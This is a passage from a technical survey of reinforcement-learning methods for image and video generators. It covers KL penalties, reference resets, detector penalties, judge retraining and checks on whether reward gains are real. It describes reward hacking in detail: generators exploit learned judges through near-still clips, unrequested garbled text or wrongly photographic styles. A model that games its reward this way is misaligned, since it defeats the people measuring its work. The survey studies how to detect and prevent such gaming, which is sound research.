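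Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, also write the divergence in terms of the predicted velocities. They derive it for the distance from the previous version of the generator, but it has the same form for the reference model. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, their formula simplifies to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{(1+a^2/2)^2}{2a^2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\;\Delta t\,\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

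The factor $(1-t)/t$ makes the penalty for the same difference in velocity 81 times as large at $t=0.1$, near the end of denoising, as at $t=0.9$, near the start. Since the early steps largely determine a clip's layout, this penalty may do more to preserve textures than to stop a generator from adding an arch or a doorway.

The full objective subtracts the sum of these penalties over all the steps. Lee and colleagues start their comparison of training methods from this objective. The sum is at least as large as the divergence between the two models' finished clips, because the models can reach the same clip by different paths.

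The penalty is separate from GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the generator from its previous version. Many small updates can still take it far from the reference model. Clipping is also imprecise because it uses the likelihood ratio of a single sampled latent. Ping and colleagues show that the logarithm of this ratio has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. At a divergence of 0.5, chance alone typically changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7 in either direction.

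Flow-DPPO replaces clipping with the exact divergence from the previous version of the generator. It blocks an update only if that divergence exceeds a threshold and the sampled ratio indicates that the update would move the generator further away. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, with several rewards raised its score on GenEval2, a test of detailed prompts, to 48.1 with Flow-DPPO, compared with 39.9 with Flow-GRPO. Flow-DPPO's divergence from the original model was also about a third smaller. Some drift therefore comes from imprecise updates and isn't needed to reach a higher reward.

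### Training with and without the penalty

The clearest evidence that the penalty can help comes from image generation. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Flow-GRPO trained with GenEval as the reward, which checks the number, color and position of objects. It also lists three other scores that were not used in training.

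| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 5.39 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL | 0.95 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 4.93 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 5.25 |

Both runs reached the same GenEval score, so the penalized run didn't keep its image quality merely by learning less.

In He and colleagues' experiments, the penalty lowered the model's GenEval score. They trained the same image model on GenEval for 2,000 steps, without dividing by the standard deviation. With $\beta=0.01$, the model scored 0.81 on GenEval and 10.17 on HPSv3, compared with 0.94 and 6.91 without the penalty. Some of the difference in quality could come from optimizing less. A fairer test would compare the penalized model with an unpenalized one stopped when it reached 0.81 on GenEval.

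A counting task shows the conflict between staying close to the reference model and eliciting capabilities. In each RL run, He et al. trained the model for 2,000 steps on prompts with one to nine objects, then asked for ten or eleven, which the original model almost never drew correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on the training task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 1% |
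| RL, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| RL, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| RL, β = 0 | 77% | 28% | 15% |

The stronger penalty cut success on ten objects by two-thirds. The weaker one barely reduced it but still slowed learning on the training task. Longer training might narrow these gaps, so the table is better evidence of how quickly each run learns than of its final performance.

Whether the KL penalty is worthwhile depends on the verifier. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares a rule-based reward with a language-model judge on school mathematics. With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter language model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent and made almost no difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the language-model judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9 percent without the penalty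 and reached 55.5 percent with it. Some recent language-model projects omit the penalty when the reward comes from rules, which fits these results.

There is less evidence for video. In the Wan-R1 experiments, Liu and colleagues varied the KL penalty on regular mazes. Exact match was 62.5 percent at $\beta=0$ and 66.7 percent at $\beta=0.1$, a difference of three mazes out of about 72. The main run, at $\beta=0.04$, scored 61.1 percent, apparently on the same test, so exact match did not improve steadily as the penalty increased. The excess length of the ball's route did fall steadily, from 6.7 percent at $\beta=0$ to 5.2 percent at $\beta=0.04$ and 3.7 percent at $\beta=0.1$. But the reward came from a rule-based checker, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether a KL penalty prevents a generator from gaming a learned judge.

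Ping and colleagues tried three strengths on FLUX.2 klein, a 9-billion-parameter image generator that they trained on several rewards at once. With $\beta=0.001$, they saw less early reward hacking on PickScore and HPSv2, and the final GenEval2 score was higher, with no loss on any other reward. Limiting gains on the easiest rewards may have let the model improve more on the harder one.

In *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026) did use a learned judge, VideoReward. They trained HunyuanVideo 1.5 on its three scores with four algorithms, including their own, SAGE-GRPO. Another, CPS, is a variant of Flow-GRPO that adds less noise. The table gives the sum of the three scores, which was 0.07 for the original model. They weighted the scores equally in one training setting, and in the other they gave text match twice the weight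 of each of the remaining two.

| Algorithm | Equal weights: no KL | Equal weights: KL | Text match doubled: no KL | Text match doubled: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.13 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| CPS | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| SAGE-GRPO | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.29 |

With equal weights, the penalty lowered the reward for all four algorithms. Zheng and colleagues write that it typically improved how the videos looked, and they attribute the higher rewards without it to reward hacking. Their numbers only partly support this. PickScore and CLIPScore, which the generators did not train on, both rose for SAGE-GRPO, but at least one of the two scores fell for each of the other three algorithms. None of these changes exceeded 0.01.

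The second setting suggests that the penalty can also stabilize training. Two runs without it ended with lower rewards than the original model, so they had failed even at maximizing the proxy. With the penalty, both ended above the original model's score.

### Penalizing some outputs more than others

Outputs that deserve their high scores don't need the penalty, so GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, applies it only to outputs with suspicious scores. For each image, GARDO calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other judges, Aesthetic and ImageReward. If the training reward is text accuracy, an image that beats 95 percent of the batch on that reward but an average of only 20 percent on the other judges has a suspicion score of 0.75. GARDO penalizes only the images with the highest suspicion scores,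 about 10 percent of them.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator when the generator has drifted too far from it, or after a set number of steps. A third component increases the advantage of good images that differ from the rest of their group. Together, these changes gave a GenEval score of 0.95 after 2,000 steps, as high as training without any penalty. Accuracy on ten objects rose to 38 percent, higher than in any run in the counting table.

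The HPSv3 score was 9.27, far above the unpenalized model's 6.73 but below the original model's 9.70. HPSv3 is a fairer check than ImageReward because ImageReward helped decide which images to penalize. The method also assumes that the other judges don't share the main judge's mistake. If all three miss an extra limb, their scores will agree and the penalty won't apply. He and colleagues leave open whether the method is practical for video, where running more judges takes a lot of compute.

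Centered Reward Distillation varies the penalty with the score. Its training target comes from the optimum derived above, where an output's reward equals $\beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, $\beta\log Z$. Nobody can compute the constant, but it is the same for every output from one prompt, so subtracting each side's average over a group of those outputs removes it. The method trains the generator to make its centered log-ratios match the centered rewards. It estimates each log-ratio by comparing how well the generator and a reference model predict the velocity on noisy copies of the output.

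That reference model changes during training, so Zhu and colleagues add a second penalty that ties the generator to the original model:

$$\beta\,\tilde R(y)\,\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{guided}}\rVert^2,\qquad 0\le\tilde R(y)\le 1.$$

An output with a score of zero gets no such penalty, so the generator can move away from failures quickly. An output with a full score gets the whole penalty, because a judge's mistakes do the most damage at high scores. Unlike GARDO, this method applies the same penalty to a correct output and an exploit with the same score.

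The velocity $v_{\text{guided}}$ comes from the original model with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. This usually makes images follow the prompt better. Without guidance, the original model is much weaker, so a strong penalty would pull the generator toward poor images. Guidance plays a similar role to the detailed prompt that made the Demonstrator in World Model Self-Distillation worth imitating.

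With GenEval as the reward, this method scored 0.93 and slightly improved the aesthetics score, from 5.39 to 5.44. With text accuracy as the reward, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.97 for DiffusionNFT, but its ImageReward score stayed at 0.87 while DiffusionNFT's fell from 0.87 to −0.81. Guidance may explain much of this advantage. Advantage Weighted Matching with guidance scored 0.96 on both text accuracy and ImageReward, although Zhu and colleagues found its images oversaturated.

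### Moving the reference model

As the generator improves, a fixed reference model becomes a worse guide for training it. One remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current generator and continue training. If each round reached its optimum, the first would end at a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$ and the second at one proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\exp(2\tilde R/\beta)$. After $i$ rounds, the result would be the same as after a single round with the original reference model and a penalty coefficient of $\beta/i$.

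In the first worked example, with $\beta=0.1$, the gamed video would be a tenth as likely as the real solution after one round, twice as likely after two and about 40 times as likely after three. Each reset of the reference model therefore weakens the protection it gave. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues let their moving reference follow the generator too quickly, the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the text reward.

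In practice, resets can work better than this calculation suggests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested them on four small language models that summarized online posts, with a stronger reward model as the final judge. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries by 8 to 16 percentage points for three models and barely changed it for the fourth. The researchers also tried weaker fixed penalties on one model, and none matched the resets. On a second task, following general instructions, resets did no better overall than a fixed penalty.

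The researchers think the path of training explains the difference. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off. As training continued, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the outputs the language model was then producing. The researchers think large gradients often indicate a narrow peak in the reward, where a slight change to an answer changes its score sharply. True quality seldom changes so abruptly, so such a peak is probably an error in the reward model.

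They therefore also penalized large gradients directly, using the objective

$$\tilde J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\tilde J(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The program calculates the gradient twice, the second time with slightly shifted weights, and uses the difference to steer toward flatter regions. It reuses the same answers, so the extra cost is small compared with generating them. With the language-model judge on school mathematics, accuracy reached 67.8 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for the KL penalty and 37.5 percent before training.

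This method fails if the judge is wrong over a broad region, as the researchers acknowledge. Nearly still videos could be such a region, since many slightly different still clips may all score well. The experiments used only language models, so the method's value for video is uncertain.

SAGE-GRPO uses two moving references. It penalizes the generator's distance from a periodically replaced copy of itself and from its previous version. When text match counted double in the reward, the generator scored 0.81 with both penalties, 0.29 with a fixed reference model, and −0.12 with no penalty. With equal weights, the moving and fixed references both scored 0.22, so the advantage depended on how the reward was weighted. In a study with 29 people, SAGE-GRPO won 68 to 86 percent of comparisons with the other three algorithms, but that result reflects the whole method, including its changes to the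 sampler, and not just the penalties.

### Anchoring to real videos

Developers can also anchor a generator to data instead of a model, by continuing to train it on real clips with the ordinary flow-matching loss during RL. This loss measures whether the generator can still produce the real clips, while the KL penalty measures whether the reference model would produce what the generator now makes.

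Suppose that 10 percent of the generator's output becomes an exploit that never appears in the data, and the rest keeps its original distribution. The probability of each real clip falls by a tenth, which lowers its log-probability by about 0.1 however strange the exploit is. If the reference model produced the exploit once in a million clips, the generator's KL divergence from the reference model would be about 1.06, and larger for a rarer exploit. The small change in the log-probability of real clips, compared with the KL divergence, may be why the real-video anchor in Su and colleagues' experiment slowed the generator's collapse without preventing it.

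### When a small divergence isn't enough

Even a very small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good outputs if the judge's errors can be extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

For example, suppose the chance that a reference output scores above $s$ is $1/s^2$. Scores above a million occur once in a trillion outputs. A generator that produces them 0.1 percent of the time and otherwise copies the reference model has an average score of at least 1,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02. If those scores are errors, the generator has a very high proxy reward and almost the same true quality as before, because 99.9 percent of its outputs haven't changed. With an exponential tail, where the chance is $e^{-s}$, each extra point of score adds about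 as much to the divergence as to the reward, so a strong enough penalty can offset the gain in reward.

The theorem may not apply to current judges. Kwa and colleagues measured open reward models for language and found errors consistent with light tails, and a score between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail. Group-relative advantages are also limited, to at most $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ clips, or about 4.8 for 24 clips. But ordinary reward hacking doesn't require extreme errors, and a difference of 0.3 was enough in the worked example.

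Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) propose a stricter measure in *Correlated Proxies*, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(p\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-1.$$

It uses the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so rare outputs cost far more. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the reference model's outputs, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated error. A change in the generator can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which gives

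$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 4, the formula guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy reward rises by more than 1.2 standard deviations. This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite.

Chi-squared divergence, the stricter measure, conflicts with elicitation more than KL divergence does. Raising a success rate from 1 to 50 percent gives a KL divergence of about 1.6 and a chi-squared divergence of about 24. If the success rate starts at 0.1 percent, the KL divergence is 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 249. Chi-squared divergence is also awkward for flow models because, for one Gaussian denoising step, it equals $e^{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}-1$. A KL divergence of 5 then corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000.

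The guarantee also depends on knowing $\kappa$. If the reference model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 500 clips will contain only about five successes for estimating how well the judge's scores track the truth.

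## Improving the judge and checking the gain

Keeping a generator close to its reference model doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Developers can also change the reward so that gamed outputs no longer score well, most directly by penalizing an exploit they have already seen.

### Penalizing known exploits

None of the eight scores that Hong and colleagues tested reliably detected structural faults such as duplicated limbs, so they built ArtifactReward, a judge that checks only for such faults. It is an ordinary VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given a question that a program tuned on about 200 labeled images. The program started with a plain question about unrealistic artifacts, showed a language model some of the VLM's mistakes, and had that model rewrite the question. It kept the best versions and repeated the process. The final question names specific faults, such as blending errors, and tells the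 VLM to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability that the VLM answers "no" rather than "yes".

ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs, compared with 133 for ImageReward, the next best score. Its effect on training was clearest with the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. Training on HPS alone lowered that model's realism score on WISE from 0.547 to 0.475, while training on HPS and ArtifactReward together raised it to 0.661. However, the aesthetics score was lower, at 0.582 instead of 0.653, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color.

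ArtifactReward still preferred the faulty image in 39 pairs, or nearly one in five. If those images share a fault, a generator could learn to produce it.

A generator can also learn to game a penalty. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, with a model of human preference and two checklists. One checklist covers what the prompt requests, and the other covers what the image should leave out and applies only to prompts that leave little room for invention. The researchers examined 205 of the trained model's failures and found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled text nobody had requested and made images look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration.

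A VLM can spot garbled text in a single image, but it can't easily tell whether the image is too realistic. To detect that exploit, the VLM compares the image with one that the frozen original model made from the same prompt, and picks the one that looks more photographic. It judges each pair in both orders, in case it favors whichever image comes first.

The detectors can only take reward away. Let $z$ be an image's preference score, measured in standard deviations from the batch average, and let $v$ be 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The training program replaces $z$ with

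$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0).$$

Under the one-sided rule, an image with an exploit and a score of 1.2 gets 0, while an image with an exploit and a score of −0.4 keeps its score. Images without the exploit get no bonus. The model trained with this rule beat the original in 63.5 percent of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Ban and colleagues instead added a reward for passing the detectors, the trained model won 52.6 percent.

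But the model trained without any detectors had a win rate of 64.2 percent, so the detectors did not improve the overall result. They did change the model's strengths. Clean text accounted for 9 percent of its wins with them and 3 percent without them. Averaging the weights of the two models gave a win rate of 66.0 percent, better than either alone. Under the rule, an image with an exploit can still get a preference score of 0, higher than a clean but unattractive image gets. Developers also can't write a detector for an exploit they haven't noticed.

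### Asking more judges and more questions

Several judges may catch mistakes that one judge misses. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three VLMs as judges to train language models to write Python code that draws a physical event, such as a ball rolling off a ramp. A program runs the code to make a video, and each VLM answers between 4 and 12 true/false questions about it. The reward follows the majority vote. In the main experiments, an animation earns a reward only if every answer is "true".

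How much voting helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of clips succeed and the judge passes 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, 68 percent of the rewarded clips are failures. With three such judges whose mistakes are independent, a majority passes 97.2 percent of successes and 2.8 percent of failures, so the share of rewarded clips that are failures falls to 35 percent. If all three make the same mistakes, that share stays at 68 percent.

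Wang and colleagues took votes from Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V. Weng and Huang found that models from the same three families often missed errors in the middle of a sequence, so the votes are probably far from independent.

Asking the judges several questions prevents a generator from earning the full reward by satisfying only one of them. But if an animation breaks a single requirement, the judges will catch it only if they answer the relevant question correctly. The questions may also leave out a requirement. When Wang and colleagues checked 50 of their RL examples by hand, 20 percent fell short of their standards, mostly because of ambiguous descriptions or incomplete questions.

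An all-or-nothing reward also treats a near miss like a complete failure. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit instead. Its judge breaks a prompt into smaller yes/no questions and scores an image by the share answered yes. Suppose four images satisfy 1, 2, 2 and 3 of a prompt's four requirements. An all-or-nothing reward gives each image zero, so the generator learns nothing from them. Partial credit gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, which produce advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

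Training with a yes/no judge raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.68, while training with OmniVerifier-C1 raised it to 0.77. FLUX.1-dev started at 0.68 and reached 0.70 with the yes/no judge and 0.79 with OmniVerifier-C1. The two judges had similar accuracy on a separate test of visual judgment, 67.2 and 68.4 percent, so most of the advantage probably came from partial credit.

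Liu and colleagues prove that partial credit ranks outputs perfectly if quality is defined as the number of requirements satisfied and the judge answers every question correctly. But requirements may not matter equally. A ball that passes through a wall to reach the exit and a ball that follows the right route but stops one step short could each satisfy three of four requirements and get the same score.

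When a task has one correct answer, the developer can also show the judge that answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on an image editor that draws solutions to puzzles. One judge had to work out the solution from the puzzle and its rules, while the other could compare the drawing with a picture of the correct solution. The table gives average scores out of 100. The harder puzzles did not appear in training.

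| Puzzle | SFT | RL, judge without the solution | RL, judge with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 56.8 | 67.8 | 85.3 |
| Harder maze | 19.0 | 34.8 | 51.9 |
| Sudoku | 63.6 | 77.7 | 90.0 |
| Harder Sudoku | 30.0 | 50.7 | 63.0 |

Giving the judge the solution means it doesn't have to solve the puzzle. This doesn't help with requests such as "cut the carrots", which many different clips could satisfy, and it could lead the judge to penalize a legal route through a maze that differs from the one in the picture. For mazes, a rule-based checker may be better if it can reliably extract the route.

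### Cleaner labels and larger judges

A developer can also improve the data a judge learns from. Lian and colleagues trained a judge, SoliReward, on 250,000 videos that annotators had passed or failed, because people agree more often on pass-or-fail labels than on comparisons. They paired passed videos with failed ones, even when the two came from different prompts, and trained the judge to score the passed video higher.

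These pairs don't stop the judge from scoring one good video far above another because of some irrelevant feature. Lian and colleagues therefore added pairs of passed videos and treated them as ties, with the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The researchers did not treat pairs of failed videos as ties, because one failure may be much worse than another.

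The ties raised the judge's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6 to 78.3 percent, but they improved the generator trained with it. HunyuanVideo's score for realistic human figures on VBench-2.0, a newer version of VBench, was 0.900 with the ties and 0.869 without them. Its score on VideoReward's motion-quality measure was also higher with the ties, at 0.33 compared with 0.17, but this is weaker evidence because that measure strongly favors clips with less motion.

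GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so shrinking all the score differences equally would have no effect. The ties probably helped by reducing the number of clips with unusually high scores. This fits Lian and colleagues' finding that the top-ranked clips in each group had smaller advantages.

Larger judges can help too. Lian and colleagues saw clear gains when they increased SoliReward from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but smaller gains at 14 billion. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) went up to 26 billion. Its judge compares a new image with a reference image and gives the probability that the new one is better. The original generator makes several images for each prompt, and the judge picks the best ones as references.

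People rated how well the trained generators' outputs matched the prompts. Seedream 3.0, an image generator, started at 74.1 out of 100. For Seedance 1.0, a video generator, the table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained model minus the share in which they preferred the original.

| Judge's parameters | Judge's accuracy, familiar data | Judge's accuracy, unfamiliar data | Seedream score | Seedance preference |
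|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 | +28% |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 | +32% |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 | +41% |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 | +45% |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 | +49% |

The 4-billion-parameter judge was less accurate on familiar data than the 2-billion-parameter one, but it trained a better generator. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar data is a better guide to how well a judge will train a generator. This makes sense because training moves the generator away from the judge's original data. But the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges had the same accuracy on unfamiliar data and different results, so it isn't a complete guide.

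The benefit of a larger judge also depends on the generator. With FLUX.1-dev, enlarging the judge from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters raised the final score only from 70.7 to 73.6. These ratings covered only the match to the prompt, so motion or appearance could get worse without lowering them.

### Retraining the judge with the generator

Even a good judge can become unreliable as the generator changes. Su and colleagues address this with CoRe, which retrains the judge throughout training. Their judge reads latents, and it is the same design that led to blurred and nearly still videos when they kept it frozen. Each iteration works as follows:

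1. The program selects a prompt with two real videos, one that people preferred and one of lower quality. The generator produces a partly denoised latent for the same prompt, and the program adds noise to the real videos' latents until all three are equally noisy.
2. With the generator frozen, the program updates the judge so that the preferred video scores above both the generated one and the low-quality one. It repeats the first two steps ten times, with new samples each time.
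3. With the judge's scoring layers frozen, the program updates the generator once.

If $s_+$, $s_-$ and $s_g$ are the judge's scores for the preferred, low-quality and generated latents, the judge's loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{s_g-s_+}\right)+0.5\,\log\left(1+e^{s_--s_+}\right).$$

With only the first term, the judge could learn to recognize generated videos by traces that no viewer would notice. The generator would then learn to remove those traces without making better videos. The second term prevents the judge from relying on those traces alone, because that term compares two real videos.

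The generator's loss has three parts. The main part, $\max(0,\,s_+-s_g)$, falls to zero once the generated latent scores as high as the preferred real one, so it stops pushing the score higher. The second part, the feature anchor, pulls the judge's internal features for the generated latent toward those for the preferred video. The third is the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos.

Retraining the judge isn't enough by itself. In one experiment, Su and colleagues retrained it but gave the generator a fixed target score and no feature anchor. Dynamic degree, the percentage of clips with clear motion, rose from 68 to 90 by step 300 and then fell to 19 by step 750. The judge scored both real and generated latents at about 0.55, so the generator could never reach its target of 0.9, and training kept changing it to raise its score.

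To isolate the other parts, the researchers started three versions from the same checkpoint and trained each generator for another 100 steps.

| Version | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Fixed target | 56.9 | 64.1 |
| Target set by the real video | 69.4 | 65.9 |
| Target set by the real video, with feature anchor | 81.9–84.7 | 61.2–61.5 |

The target set by the real video prevented the loss of motion, and the feature anchor increased motion. The anchor works partly by making the generator copy the camera and object movement of the real video for the same prompt, which is closer to learning from demonstrations than to eliciting an ability. The last row doesn't match the main results for CoRe, where the dynamic degree is 86.7 and the imaging quality is 64.4. Imaging quality fell in both cases.

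CoRe raised the overall VBench score of Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B from 83.96 to 84.92, which Su and colleagues report as the highest among the methods they compare. That ranking is doubtful because almost all the other totals in their comparison equal four-fifths of the quality score plus one-fifth of the score for matching the prompt. On that formula, CoRe would score 84.76, just below the 84.78 of SIPO, a method that trains on preference pairs. Either way, the improvement over the original model is small, and it comes from automatic scores on one small generator. CoRe more clearly succeeded in avoiding the collapse in motion, and it took only about eight GPU-hours.

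*SHIFT* also alternates between updating its judges and its generator, and keeps training the generator on real videos. The judges take optical flow and the paths of randomly chosen points as input. They learn only to separate real videos from generated ones, an approach Su and colleagues warn against. The risk may be smaller here because the judges receive only motion data and so have fewer irrelevant traces to use.

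### Checking whether the gain is real

A rising reward doesn't show which judge is best or whether the outputs have improved. In the physics-animation study, Wang and colleagues also tried a language model that judged the code without seeing the video. Its rewards were at least as high as the VLMs', but the models trained with it made worse animations.

A held-out judge is a better check, particularly if it comes from a different model family. When Ban and colleagues' comparisons were repeated with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the win rate of the model trained without detectors fell from 64.2 to 56.1 percent, more than halving its lead over 50 percent. Some of the drop is probably due to selection, because the researchers had used Gemini's verdicts to choose the best of five checkpoints. Wang and colleagues tested with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which was not a training judge but belongs to the same family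 as one.

Human ratings avoid the blind spots that AI judges share. On Arena, a website where people compare images without knowing which model made them, Ban and colleagues' final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the original. Each score has an uncertainty of about 13 points, and the 69-point difference means people would prefer the new model in about 60 percent of direct comparisons. The preference model learned from votes on the same site, so this is good evidence that Arena's users like the images, but not necessarily that the images are correct.

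People can miss a brief illegal move as easily as a VLM can, so it helps to include some tasks with exact answers in the test. A developer who trains a generator on household tasks could add mazes or cup-and-ball puzzles and grade them with a program, such as the object tracker that revealed the failure of Wan-R1's VLM judge. The most useful outputs to check are those the judge accepted. If 10 out of 100 accepted clips are failures, the true failure rate among accepted clips is probably between 5 and 18 percent.

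Testing on new tasks gives another kind of evidence about whether a gain is real. OmniVerifier-C1's gains on harder mazes suggest that the image editor learned more than the answers to its training puzzles. But the test needs a reliable grader, because an exploit such as producing a nearly still clip could also transfer. Poor transfer doesn't prove gaming either, since Wan-R1 earned its trap-field scores from a rule-based checker rather than a learned judge and still failed when the textures changed.

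Breaking a score into stages can also help. In the physics-animation study, the pass rate of a 7-billion-parameter language model rose from 4.4 percent after SFT to 11.1 percent after RL, while the share of attempts that produced a playable video rose from 30.0 to 81.5 percent. Among playable videos, the pass rate was about 15 percent before RL and 14 percent after it. Most of the gain seems to come from producing playable videos more often, not from better physics. Wang and colleagues report a separate analysis in which RL improved accuracy even after they controlled for these earlier stages, so the physics may have improved somewhat too.

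### Reward variance as a warning

Wu and colleagues suggest watching how much the reward varies during training. With their smaller judges, the variation nearly disappeared late in training, while with the 26-billion-parameter judge it remained large. They interpret low variation as a sign that the generator has settled on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs.

A fall in the variance of the judge's scores is a useful warning because detecting it needs no extra judging, but it can have other causes. A generator that has mastered its task will also get similar scores every time. Variance also depends on the judge's scale, since probabilities close to 1 leave little room for differences. High variance doesn't prove safety, because a judge that gives random scores would also produce it. A fall in variance is therefore mainly a reason to compare several outputs for the same prompt.

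### What agreement figures can hide

Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence of reward hacking, mainly because people continued to agree with the test judge. Agreement was 100.0 percent for the original 7-billion-parameter model, 88.2 percent after SFT and 88.7 percent after RL.

The first figure is almost meaningless, because the original model never passed and rarely produced a playable video. The other two are also easier to reach than they appear. If people accepted 11 percent of the animations, a judge that rejected everything would agree with them 89 percent of the time.

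The same agreement rate can also be consistent with very different human acceptance rates. After RL, the VLM passed 11.1 percent of the animations and disagreed with people on 11.3 percent. If all of its passes were mistakes, people would have accepted only 0.2 percent. If all the disagreements were animations that the VLM had wrongly rejected, people would have accepted 22.4 percent. The next table gives these limits for each stage, assuming that the pass rates and agreement figures cover the same outputs.

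| Stage | VLM's pass rate | Agreement with people | Possible human pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0% |
| SFT | 4.4% | 88.2% | 7.4–16.2% |
| RL | 11.1% | 88.7% | 0.2–22.4% |

The agreement figures are therefore compatible with a large improvement after SFT, no change, or a decline, though a decline is unlikely given how many more videos became playable. The human pass rate at each stage would show which occurred. The share of animations accepted by the judge that people also accepted would show whether the judge's false positives had become more common.

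Agreement is more informative when successes are common. Wang and colleagues also compared their test judge with people on 2,136 animations by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger language model, and found that they agreed 87.8 percent of the time. The judge passed about 27 percent of these animations. If people passed a similar share, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them only about 73 percent of the time. Two people agreed with each other 87 percent of the time before they discussed their differences, so the judge agreed with their final verdict about as often as they had first agreed with each other.

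### Two ways to misjudge an ability

An evaluator can credit a generator with an ability it lacks. This happens when the generator satisfies the judge without doing the task, and the evaluator measures success with the same judge or a similar one. Held-out judges, human ratings and exact checks help catch this error.

An evaluator can also miss an ability the model has because the judge rewarded something else. Someone who trained the Wan-R1 generator only with the VLM judge might have concluded that it was bad at mazes, although the same generator did much better when trained with a rule-based reward. An exact check of the failed run wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the generator does solve few mazes after that training.

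To catch the second error, the evaluator has to try to elicit the ability another way, such as with a different judge, a better prompt or SFT on a few good examples. Giving the model more attempts also helps. In the physics-animation study, the SFT model passed 4.4 percent of the time on average, but with eight attempts it passed at least once on 18.3 percent of the tasks. In a test for a dangerous ability, a failed RL run is weak evidence of safety until the evaluator has checked that the reward favored that ability.
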